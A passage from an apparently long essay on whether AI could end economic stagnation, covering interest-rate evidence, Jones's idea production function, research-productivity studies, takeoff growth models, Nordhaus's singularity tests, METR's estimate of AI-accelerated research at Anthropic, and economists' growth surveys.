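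The test depends on knowing what the interest rate would have been without AI. Even without AI, the model's rate was more than a point above the actual one, and aging and other slow changes had moved real rates by about 4 points since 1970. Changes of that size could hide an AI effect of 3 points, but not one of 13. So low rates were good evidence that investors didn't expect an imminent takeoff, but weaker evidence about the next thirty years.

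Another objection is that the people who set bond prices may not be the people AI makes rich. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Good news about AI could enrich owners of risky assets and leave buyers of safe bonds expecting less. Chow and his coauthors had anticipated the point about inequality, replying that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices and that 30 percent growth would have to benefit people widely. The first reply fails if the newly wealthy mostly own shares and leave bonds to others.

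Uncertainty can lower interest rates too, because people who fear losing their jobs save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Someone who expects a treatment for aging to go on sale in 2045, for example, has good reason to save for it.

The most direct evidence goes against the simple version of the test. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the standard equation, investors must have cut their growth forecasts or judged an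 extreme outcome less likely, and either would be an odd response to faster AI progress. Maresca's mechanism is one alternative explanation. Another is a new saving glut, in which AI's gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income.

Real rates have risen since their pandemic low but remain ordinary. On May 20, 2026, investors were pricing in a real rate of about 2 percent for the five years starting in 2031, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. That is well above the negative natural rate Summers described in 2013, but below the 2.8 percent that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's model gives for a world without transformative AI. By their test, investors still don't expect explosive growth by the mid-2030s. But if good news about AI lowers bond yields, as it seems to have done since 2022, we can't tell from a 2 percent rate how likely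 investors think a takeoff is.

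## Are ideas getting harder to find?

Summers took no position on whether invention had slowed. Gordon and Cowen said it had, but argued mostly from examples such as plumbing, airliners and high-school graduation. Growth theorists, above all Charles Jones, had already expressed a similar pessimism in an equation, which can explain how growth stays steady for a century while discovery requires steadily more research effort.

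### The idea production function

Because everyone can use the same idea at once, living standards depend on the total number of ideas rather than the number per person. In 1990 Paul Romer, who later won the Nobel prize, built this property into a model in which a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. More researchers should then have meant faster growth, but the United States kept adding researchers and growth stayed near 2 percent. In 1995 Jones changed the model to fit. His version, the idea production function, is

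knowledge growth = θ *L*^λ *A*^(φ−1)

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, measured so that 1 percent more of it eventually raises output per hour by 1 percent. *L* is the number of researchers, and the constant θ measures how efficiently they work. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

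The last symbol, φ, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, *A* drops out of the equation and Romer's result returns. If φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers find new ideas, but the number found each year rises more slowly than the stock of ideas, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. If φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, as when people fish out a lake, and each researcher finds fewer new ideas as the stock grows.

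Suppose the number of researchers grows by *n* percent a year and knowledge by *g* percent. The first effect raises the right-hand side by λ*n* percent a year, and the second lowers it by (1 − φ)*g* percent. Growth is steady when the two cancel:

*g* = λ*n*/(1 − φ)

If λ is 1, φ is −2 and *n* is 4 percent, knowledge grows 4/3, or about 1.3, percent a year. At these rates, knowledge doubles in 52 years while the number of researchers grows eightfold, which is the increase needed to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. That rate doesn't depend on the constant θ, so raising θ through better universities or a better grant system would make a country permanently richer but speed up its growth only for a time.

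### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020; first circulated in 2017) measured research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number is research spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers. A field that spends $10 billion when such workers earn $100,000 counts as having 100,000 researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment.

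| | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Throughout the period in the first row, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Chipmakers kept up that pace only by spending far more on research. Soybean yields also grew at a roughly steady rate. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by more than research effort rose, because TFP growth dropped to a little over half its earlier rate. By these figures, the country must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

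The medical results are less uniform. For breast cancer, research productivity rose in the decade before 1985, but the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial then fell from more than 16 in 1985 to less than 1 in 2006. Among publicly traded companies, research productivity fell by roughly 10 percent a year on average, with wide differences between firms.

These results imply very different values of φ. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by (1 − φ) percent for every 1 percent that knowledge grows. In chips, research productivity fell about 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew 35 percent, so φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, φ is about −2, as in the example above. If the number of researchers grew 4 percent a year in both, steady growth would be about 20 percent a year in chips and 1.3 percent in the economy.

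One possible reason for the decline is that people must learn more before they can contribute anything new. In 2009 Benjamin Jones of Northwestern found that as fields accumulated knowledge, inventors made their first invention at an older age and worked in larger teams.

### Steady growth from sources that can't last

Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that American growth could have stayed stable even if discovery was becoming much harder, because schooling and the share of American workers doing research had both kept rising. The research share had tripled since 1950, to about three quarters of 1 percent. Neither can rise forever, since schooling has limits, which Gordon and Cowen later stressed, and not everyone can be a researcher.

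Jones compared this to an economy in Solow's model where people save a larger share of income every year. Output per worker could then grow steadily at a rate the economy couldn't sustain, and growth would slow only when the saving rate stopped rising. So even 125 years of steady growth can't show that the rate is permanent. Jones attributed about 80 percent of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising education and research effort, and less than 20 percent to the growth of the world's population. He had called an earlier draft "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth".

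Cowen cited this estimate as showing that 80 percent of growth came from applying ideas people already had. That description is misleading, because much of the 80 percent comes from a growing research effort, which produces new ideas. But Cowen was right that that growth would be hard to repeat.

In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and Jones updated the calculation for a session of the American Economic Association's annual meeting. They divided growth in US output per hour from 1950 to 2007, about 2 percent a year, as follows.

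| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of growth, percent |
|---|---|---|
| More education and other worker skills | 0.4 | 20 |
| Larger share of workers doing research in the advanced countries | 1.2 | 58 |
| Larger population to draw researchers from | 0.4 | 21 |

Only the growth in the last row can continue indefinitely, and only if population keeps growing. Taken literally, this would reduce long-run growth to 0.4 percent a year, far below the 1.4 percent that Gordon forecast for GDP per person in 2007–27. Fernald and Jones didn't say when this would happen.

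The split depends on the strong assumption that research caused all the growth in knowledge, which is inferred from TFP. By this measure, knowledge grew 1.61 percent a year while research effort grew 4.2 percent. Under that assumption, each 1 percent of extra research effort yields 0.38 percent more knowledge. If some TFP growth had other causes, such as better management, research contributed less than the table shows.

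Fernald and Jones also gave several reasons why the slowdown might come late or not at all. China and India have more than a third of the world's people and had so far contributed little to the technological frontier. China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it awarded 25 percent more than the United States. The difficulty of discovery could also change. Ideas might become easier to find past some point, come in waves with each general-purpose technology, or run out.

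They predicted slower growth from human research, but their most speculative possibility was that machines would replace workers. As machines take over more tasks, capital's share of income rises, and in Solow's model a higher capital share means that the same TFP growth supports faster long-run income growth. If TFP grows 1 percent a year, income grows 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of income, 3 percent when it earns two thirds, and 10 percent when it earns nine tenths. If capital could replace labor entirely, they wrote, growth could explode, with incomes becoming infinite in finite time. They added that computers and robots might replace labor in research too.

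### Are there too many researchers in the count?

Duplicated research can make the statistics exaggerate how much research has grown, and therefore how much research productivity has fallen. If λ is 0.5, a 23-fold increase in researchers is equivalent to only a 4.8-fold increase, but research productivity in the whole economy still fell about 9-fold, rather than 41-fold. This adjustment hardly changes the forecast, because long-run growth depends on the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, and a smaller λ leads to a less negative estimate of φ.

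Another possible explanation is that the best researchers entered the profession first. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that as more people choose research, the average recruit becomes less suited to the work, so output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find. The fall ends when the share of people choosing research stops rising. Dividing research spending by wages corrects for this only to the extent that weaker researchers earn less. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, some of the measured decline is temporary and φ is less negative than −2.

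Falling productivity in research on old technologies, such as the steam locomotive, might also not matter if researchers kept moving to new ones. Bloom and colleagues addressed this with their figures for firms, which can change products, and for the whole economy, which includes every new industry. Some theorists had instead suggested that growing numbers of researchers were spreading out over growing numbers of products, so that the effort behind each product stayed the same. The results for chips and soybeans are hard to reconcile with that, because research on those products rose about 20-fold.

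A 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, mentioned on Nintil, a blog that reviews research on science and growth, applied the method to firms in Germany and China and found declining research productivity there, as in the United States.

### Is percentage growth the right test?

Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as a fixed amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this benchmark. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* makes a similar complaint, comparing growth to a vehicle's speed and research to its fuel. A faster vehicle may need more fuel to gain another 1 percent in speed, even if the fuel is no worse.

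This objection reverses the conclusion for chips, because ideas became much easier to find if progress is measured by the number of transistors added. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. The average researcher therefore added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year at the end of the period as at the start.

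The objection doesn't hold for the economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, productivity has risen only three- or fourfold while growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold, so each researcher now adds less than a tenth as much to productivity as in the 1930s, even in absolute terms. Percentages are also the right measure for judging whether incomes will keep growing 2 percent a year, even if they are a poor measure of ideas.

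### More patents, less growth

All these estimates infer the output of ideas from productivity growth. If regulation or weak competition slows that growth, the method will wrongly count the slowdown as a decline in research productivity. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas separately from productivity by counting patents. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of all private US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. In their data, as in earlier work, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

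But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, as did the number of breakthrough patents and the number of times other firms cited the patents. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent near the end. Simple patent counts per research dollar fell among publicly listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues had studied, but those companies held a shrinking share of patents. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent as information and professional services firms gained share. Studies of large manufacturers would have missed much of this shift.

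Firms whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken. But the part of growth not explained by patents and the other measured factors declined, especially after 2002. The economists therefore concluded that something other than a shortage of ideas was holding growth back.

This is the most serious challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Fort and her coauthors acknowledge that the ideas that matter most for growth may not be patented. A patent can help a firm take customers from its rivals, which raises the firm's sales without making the economy more productive. The researchers also suggest that firms may now gain less from each other's ideas. If so, research yields less growth for the country, even though it is still profitable for the firms that do it.

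Their results are also consistent with φ below 1. Rising patents per research dollar suggest that φ is positive, well above the −2 that the productivity figures imply. But for Romer's model to hold, patents per unit of research would have to rise as fast as the stock of knowledge. If φ were 0.5 and λ were 1, increasing the number of researchers by 4 percent a year would produce long-run growth of 8 percent a year, so a lack of ideas could hardly explain recent slow growth. Growth would still fade, however, if the number of researchers stopped rising.

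### When the number of researchers stops rising

In the example with φ at −2, suppose growth in the number of researchers drops from 4 percent a year to zero. Knowledge growth then falls from 1.3 percent a year to half that after 25 years and a quarter of it after 75. It never reaches zero, and knowledge eventually passes any given level. When discovery gets harder, a constant research effort therefore produces ever slower growth, but invention doesn't end, as some readers of Gordon feared it would. Slowing growth is still a serious prospect for countries with falling birth rates. Jones (2023) repeated the warning to central bankers at Jackson Hole in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, still describing rising education and research effort as temporary sources of growth.

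This forecast assumes that researchers are people, but the equation does not require *L* to be a number of humans. If firms could build researchers, the growth of *L* would no longer depend on births and schooling. Even with φ at −2, knowledge could grow 30 percent a year if effective research effort more than doubled annually. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast, but research effort might if machines could copy a researcher's work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that automating research could remove the limit on growth, but that explosive growth might still not follow if some essential research tasks remained hard to speed up.

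## How did takeoff models reach the opposite conclusion?

Most takeoff models use some version of the feedback in Charles Jones's idea production function, but they let firms build researchers and other workers the way they build trucks. With that change, growth can keep accelerating even if each idea is harder to find than the last.

### Good, Simon and Hanson

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The Yale economist William Nordhaus quotes the passage in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) and remarks that computer scientists' discussions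 of the idea contain no explicit economics.

That year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can, yet he expected productivity to grow only about as fast as before. Nordhaus thinks the two predictions are inconsistent. Simon had assumed that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, but if machines can do every job, that share should rise, and growth should rise with it.

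Robin Hanson, later Cowen's colleague at George Mason, put such machines into a standard growth model. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), announced on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, he reported that steady growth could rise tenfold or more. The abstract of a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes how this happens. Computers at first take only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage. They make people in the remaining jobs more productive, so wages rise. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices.

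With Hanson's numbers, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing improves, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate the economy doubles every two years. Invention doesn't have to speed up in this model, because computers keep getting cheaper at their usual pace and now make up most of the workforce.

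### Yudkowsky's loop

Eliezer Yudkowsky was closer to Good's original idea. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he asked how much an AI would gain by using its own thinking to improve itself. Progress accelerates if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but peters out if the returns shrink fast enough. He looked for clues in human evolution, chess programs and Moore's law, but did not arrive at an agreed number for the returns.

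Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* gives the arithmetic. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

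This sum changes little if ideas get harder to find. In Bloom and colleagues' data, research effort on chips rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15 percent more work than the one before. With that correction, the series adds up to 4.7 years instead of four. The main problem is the assumption that chip research consists entirely of thinking. Someone has to build the factory and run the test wafers through it, and a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the results.

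### Extrapolating from thousands of years

Other forecasts started from history. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), a magazine article for engineers, Hanson divided the past into eras with different growth rates. The human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, every thousand years or so under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The two transitions multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and about 65. Another jump in that range would produce an economy that doubles every three weeks to three months. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes such an economy, run by software copies of human brains. But two transitions are very little evidence to extrapolate from, and we can't infer from them when a third would come or whether AI would cause it.

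David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), published by Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the best fit, a bigger economy grew faster, and the median path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out, not as a literal forecast, but he also saw it as a reason to doubt that steady growth is the natural state. Growth in recent decades has been slower than his equation predicts, and the figures for early history are partly guesswork.

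Davidson, who built on Roodman's work, explained both the long acceleration of growth and its end. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI could restore the loop if it let firms turn output into workers again. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

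This theory implies slow growth while people are the scarce input and fast growth once they aren't, so the slowdown in rich countries isn't evidence against a takeoff.

### Why harder ideas don't prevent the explosion

A simple version of the argument takes a few lines. Let output be

*Y* = *AK*

where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is knowledge. Labor doesn't appear, because machines do all the work. People save a fixed share *s* of output, so capital grows by *sY* a year, ignoring wear and tear. Research also gets a fixed share of output. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the values in the earlier example for the whole economy, the idea production function gives

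new knowledge per year = *cY*/*A*²

where *c* is a constant. Dividing by *A*² makes ideas harder to find: when knowledge has doubled, the same research adds only a quarter as much to it.

Capital and knowledge both grow in proportion to *Y*, so each new unit of capital comes with *c*/(*sA*²) units of new knowledge. Added up over time, these increments make *A*³ rise linearly with *K*. Once the starting values no longer matter, *A* is proportional to *K*^(1/3), so capital has to grow eightfold for knowledge to double.

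Growth still accelerates despite this seemingly severe brake, because capital grows by *sAK* a year, which is now proportional to *K*^(4/3). With an exponent of 1, capital would grow at a steady percentage rate, but with 4/3 that rate rises as capital accumulates, and each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the last. Capital therefore doubles infinitely many times within a finite period, equal to 3 divided by its starting growth rate. The table treats growth as continuous.

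| Starting growth of capital, percent a year | Years until output grows 30 percent a year | Years until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87 | 100 |
| 5 | 47 | 60 |
| 10 | 17 | 30 |

Output can't really become infinite, so the last column only marks a date by which the model must have broken down. The middle column is more useful. Even with every job automated, an economy whose capital starts growing at 3 percent would take most of a century to reach explosive growth. A fast takeoff also needs automation to raise the starting rate, as cheap machine workers might.

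Making ideas even harder to find delays the explosion. If φ were −8 and capital started out growing at 5 percent, output would become infinite after 180 years instead of 60. But no value of φ, however negative, prevents it in this model.

### How much would machines have to do?

*Y* = *AK* is an extremely strong assumption, and no economy has come close to meeting it. It means that machines can wire a house, nurse a patient, mine copper and build more machines, and that no shortage of land, energy or minerals limits output.

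The condition for an explosion is somewhat weaker. Suppose output is proportional to *AK*^β, where β is the weight in production of everything that investment can expand. By the same steps, capital then grows in proportion to *K*^(β + 1/3), which explodes only if β is above two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu get a threshold of 0.68, using a slightly different estimate based on Bloom and colleagues' data. Capital's weight today is near one third, which makes the exponent about two thirds, so growth fades, much as Jones expected.

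So the share of production that investment can expand would have to about double. The formula also assumes that additional capital can make up for whatever people or land can't supply, but no amount of capital will do that if some of the remaining tasks are weak links.

Aghion, Jones and Jones analyzed this problem in a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume. Their results depend on which tasks machines take over.

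If machines make all goods but knowledge grows at a steady rate set outside the model, the growth rate rises without limit, yet output is finite at every date. If capital replaces people in research but not in the rest of the economy, growth explodes only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. With capital's weight at one third, φ has to be above a threshold between −0.5 and 0, depending on how one measures knowledge. The economy-wide estimate of −2 is below that range, while the estimate of 0.8 for computer chips is well above it. If the economy-wide estimate is right, automating research would not be enough for an explosion, and machines would also have to take over much of ordinary production.

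Aghion and colleagues show that growth can also stay steady. In one of their cases, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Spending shifts toward the tasks that are hard to improve, so capital's share of income can settle well below 100 percent, even when almost everything is automated. The same mechanism can prevent an explosion in research.

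### Growth from cheap workers alone

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked whether growth could reach 30 percent a year without any new knowledge. That depends on the cost of building the equivalent of one human worker, which they put at about $15,000, based on a mid-range estimate of the human brain's computing power and 2023 hardware prices. At that price, a country that invested a fifth of its output could grow faster than 30 percent a year, because each year's output would buy so many more workers.

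If the brain does ten times as much computing, also a respectable estimate, the result fails at 2023 prices, but they pointed out that the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. Their figure, however, leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that software can use hardware as efficiently as a brain does. A rush to buy chips would also raise the price of chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use, so energy need not stop growth early. Governments might restrict AI, but such restrictions can fail, as Britain's did when it tried to keep its industrial machinery secret. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and machines from being exported, but smugglers took both abroad, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the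 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warned against much confidence in this estimate because it applies growth models so far beyond the data.

The equations give conditions for an explosion, but the "about even" odds are a judgment of how likely machines are to meet them.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus had tried to check the data for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. In his model, the crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use information technology in place of labor. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their costs on technology as it gets cheaper, so its rapid improvement contributes more and more to total growth. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and even rapid progress in computing eventually adds little to growth.

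He simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce, and capital that improves 10 percent a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. Wages soar too, because output grows so fast that workers' shrinking share of it is worth more every year. Wages don't soar in Hanson's model, where a machine can do the worker's own job and the worker has to compete with it on price.

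Nordhaus compared seven signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year, with American data.

| Sign | What the data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift spending toward goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifts in spending lowered consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | No |
| TFP growth accelerates | Slight downward drift, 1949–2014 | No |
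| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Fell 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, 0.5 percent in 2000–12 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Grew slightly slower, 2000–12 | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software rose from nothing in 1960 to 1.6 percent in 2012 | Yes |
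| Wages accelerate | Growth fell from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent in 2000–13 | No |

Both positive signs were weak. If capital's share kept rising at the recent pace, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, which is about the level at which growth passes 20 percent in Nordhaus's simulation. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that the data had rejected four of the model's six predictions about production.

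In a revision under the same title, Nordhaus (2017) refined the theory, arguing that shifts in what consumers buy can speed up growth, but only substitution in production can make it unbounded. The tests in the journal version (Nordhaus 2021, *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*) still implied no singularity before 2100, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*

These tests were good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by the mid-2010s, but they are much weaker evidence about AI because the data come from decades when most computers needed a person to operate them. A machine that can do the operator's job would raise the elasticity. Several of the signs, such as faster wage growth, would also appear late. The share of information capital should move much earlier, since firms have to buy data centers before they can use them.

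### What takeoff authors made of stagnation

Takeoff authors mostly accepted the stagnationists' data. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, objected to treating 2 percent annual growth as the safe forecast. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), he calculated that 8,200 years of such growth would multiply the world economy by about 3 × 10^70. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth must therefore slow at some point, whether or not it speeds up first.

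The arithmetic is right, but growth of 2 percent could continue for several more centuries without reaching the limit. Robert Gordon, who thought such growth was already over, could accept every step of the argument. Karnofsky does show that the past 150 years of steady growth are a brief and unusual period. That is a reason not to dismiss a takeoff merely because it would be abnormal, but it doesn't make an acceleration any more likely than a slowdown.

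The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill treated stagnation as a danger in its own right. *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that technological progress could stall for a very long time because new ideas are getting harder to find and birth rates are falling. MacAskill worried that progress might stall when a civilization could make engineered pathogens but lacked good defenses against them. The longer it stayed at that stage, the greater the chance of a catastrophe. He saw AI that could do research as one possible way to avoid or end such a stagnation.

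MacAskill makes two forecasts, which are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about AI. If AI can't replace researchers, he expects something like the slow fade in growth that Jones describes, and if it can, growth may take off. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find strengthens the first forecast but does little to show whether AI will be able to do research.

### Automated research at Anthropic

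The best public evidence on that point comes from AI companies. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

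The estimate rests largely on an index of benchmark scores, which was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR 2026).

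AI wasn't the only cause of the acceleration, at least early on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thought other factors had contributed in late 2025, and found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

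Doubling the pace of progress probably requires much more than doubling research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to estimate how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Model capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. Since compute growth hadn't sped up, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have risen by the square of that speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Ideas also get used up sooner at the faster pace, so she raised her estimate to a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

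Because ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace, and it has to grow even faster for progress to accelerate further. Cotra thinks it may, since better models help researchers build better models, and Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But comparing two periods isn't enough to distinguish a lasting feedback loop from a large one-time boost.

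The evidence so far suggests that machines can now do a considerable part of the research that improves AI models. This research is unusually easy to automate because most of it happens on a computer and tests can score many of the results within hours. The explosive growth in the takeoff models also requires machines to speed up work in chip factories, power plants, clinics and building sites, which METR did not measure.

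## Did stagnationist views dominate economics, and why were takeoff models marginal?

Few economists worked on takeoff models before 2023, even though the models used largely standard equations. Most of the academic economists whose views are on record expected growth to continue at roughly its usual pace, or thought nobody could know, so the scarcity of this work does not mean the profession had accepted stagnation. Hardly any of these economists, including the optimists, mentioned AI.

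### What economists expected

In 2012 Robert Gordon called his ideas "unorthodox yet worth pondering" and described the opposite assumption, that growth would go on forever, as nearly universal since Solow's work in the 1950s. Authors like to present their views as unorthodox, but Gordon did meet opposition at once, from ITIF the same year and from Brynjolfsson on the TED stage a few months later.

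Around 2013 the University of Chicago's Booth business school polled its panel of well-known economists at leading American universities. It asked whether they agreed that future innovations would not be transformational enough to keep growth per person in the United States and western Europe as high over the next century as over the past 150 years. The Kent Clark Center's *Innovation and Growth* lists the votes:

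| Answer | Economists |
|---|---|
| Agree | 3 |
| Uncertain | 22 |
| Disagree | 10 |
| Strongly disagree | 4 |
| No opinion | 6 |

Only three of the 45 took the pessimistic side. One of them, David Autor of MIT, did so because the past 150 years had set such a high bar. Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, thought "uncertain" was the right answer but voted "disagree" because he saw little basis for the view that people were running out of ideas. Nancy Stokey of Chicago wrote that no theory or evidence could inform the question. Chicago Booth's *Will Future Innovation Help Us Live Long and Prosper?* noted that an unusually large number of panelists were uncertain.

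The statement covered a century, so "uncertain" was the safe answer, and an economist could expect twenty slow years and still disagree with it. Optimists who expected growth of 2 percent and optimists who expected 30 percent would both have disagreed, so the answers can't be used to tell them apart. None of the panelists mentioned AI in their comments. Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton came closest, with a list that included genomics, robotics and communication.

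Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts to forecast economic growth to 2100, because climate models need growth forecasts to project emissions. Each expert gave a median forecast for average growth in GDP per person, along with the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) gives interim results for eleven experts. Nine expected growth of between 1.5 and 2.7 percent a year, one expected 0.6 percent, and one 4.3 percent.

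In the final results, published in 2018, the mean forecast for world growth was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. On a normal curve with those values, growth has about a one-in-six chance of falling below 1 percent and less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of exceeding 5 percent. The experts took stagnation seriously as a risk but didn't expect it. But a world average includes poor countries catching up, so a forecast of 2.1 percent is compatible with slower growth in the United States.

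The survey is much weaker evidence about a takeoff. Davidson points out that the organizers showed the experts growth rates only for 1900–2000, told them nothing about AI, and didn't ask about outcomes with less than a 10 percent chance. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Averaging over 90 years could also hide a late takeoff. Eighty years of growth at 2 percent followed by ten years at 30 percent average out to 4.8 percent, and every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth would average less than 5 percent. Probably none of them had such a path in mind, but their answers wouldn't have shown it if they had.

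Official forecasters also became gloomier. In January 2012 most Federal Reserve policymakers expected the economy to grow by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year once temporary shocks had passed. By December 2016 their median estimate was 1.8 percent, or about 1.1 percent per person, since the population was growing by about 0.7 percent a year. That was between Gordon's earlier forecast of 1.4 percent for 2007–27 and the 0.8 percent he forecast in his 2016 book for the following 25 years. The Congressional Budget Office was cutting its productivity forecast at about the same time.

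So officials had come close to Gordon's numbers, but they could forecast slow growth because the workforce was aging and recent productivity had been weak, without believing that the great inventions were used up. By the middle of the decade, slower growth had become the official baseline, although the stagnationist theory about invention remained a minority view among the economists Booth polled. Economists who expected steady growth ignored AI as readily as those who expected decline.

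### Where the two literatures appeared

Stagnationists had better access to prestigious outlets, but several of their best-known works went through no more journal review than the takeoff papers did.

| Work | Outlet | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen 2011 | E-book | No journal review |
| Gordon 2012 | National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper | No journal review |
| Summers 2013 | Speech at an IMF conference | No journal review |
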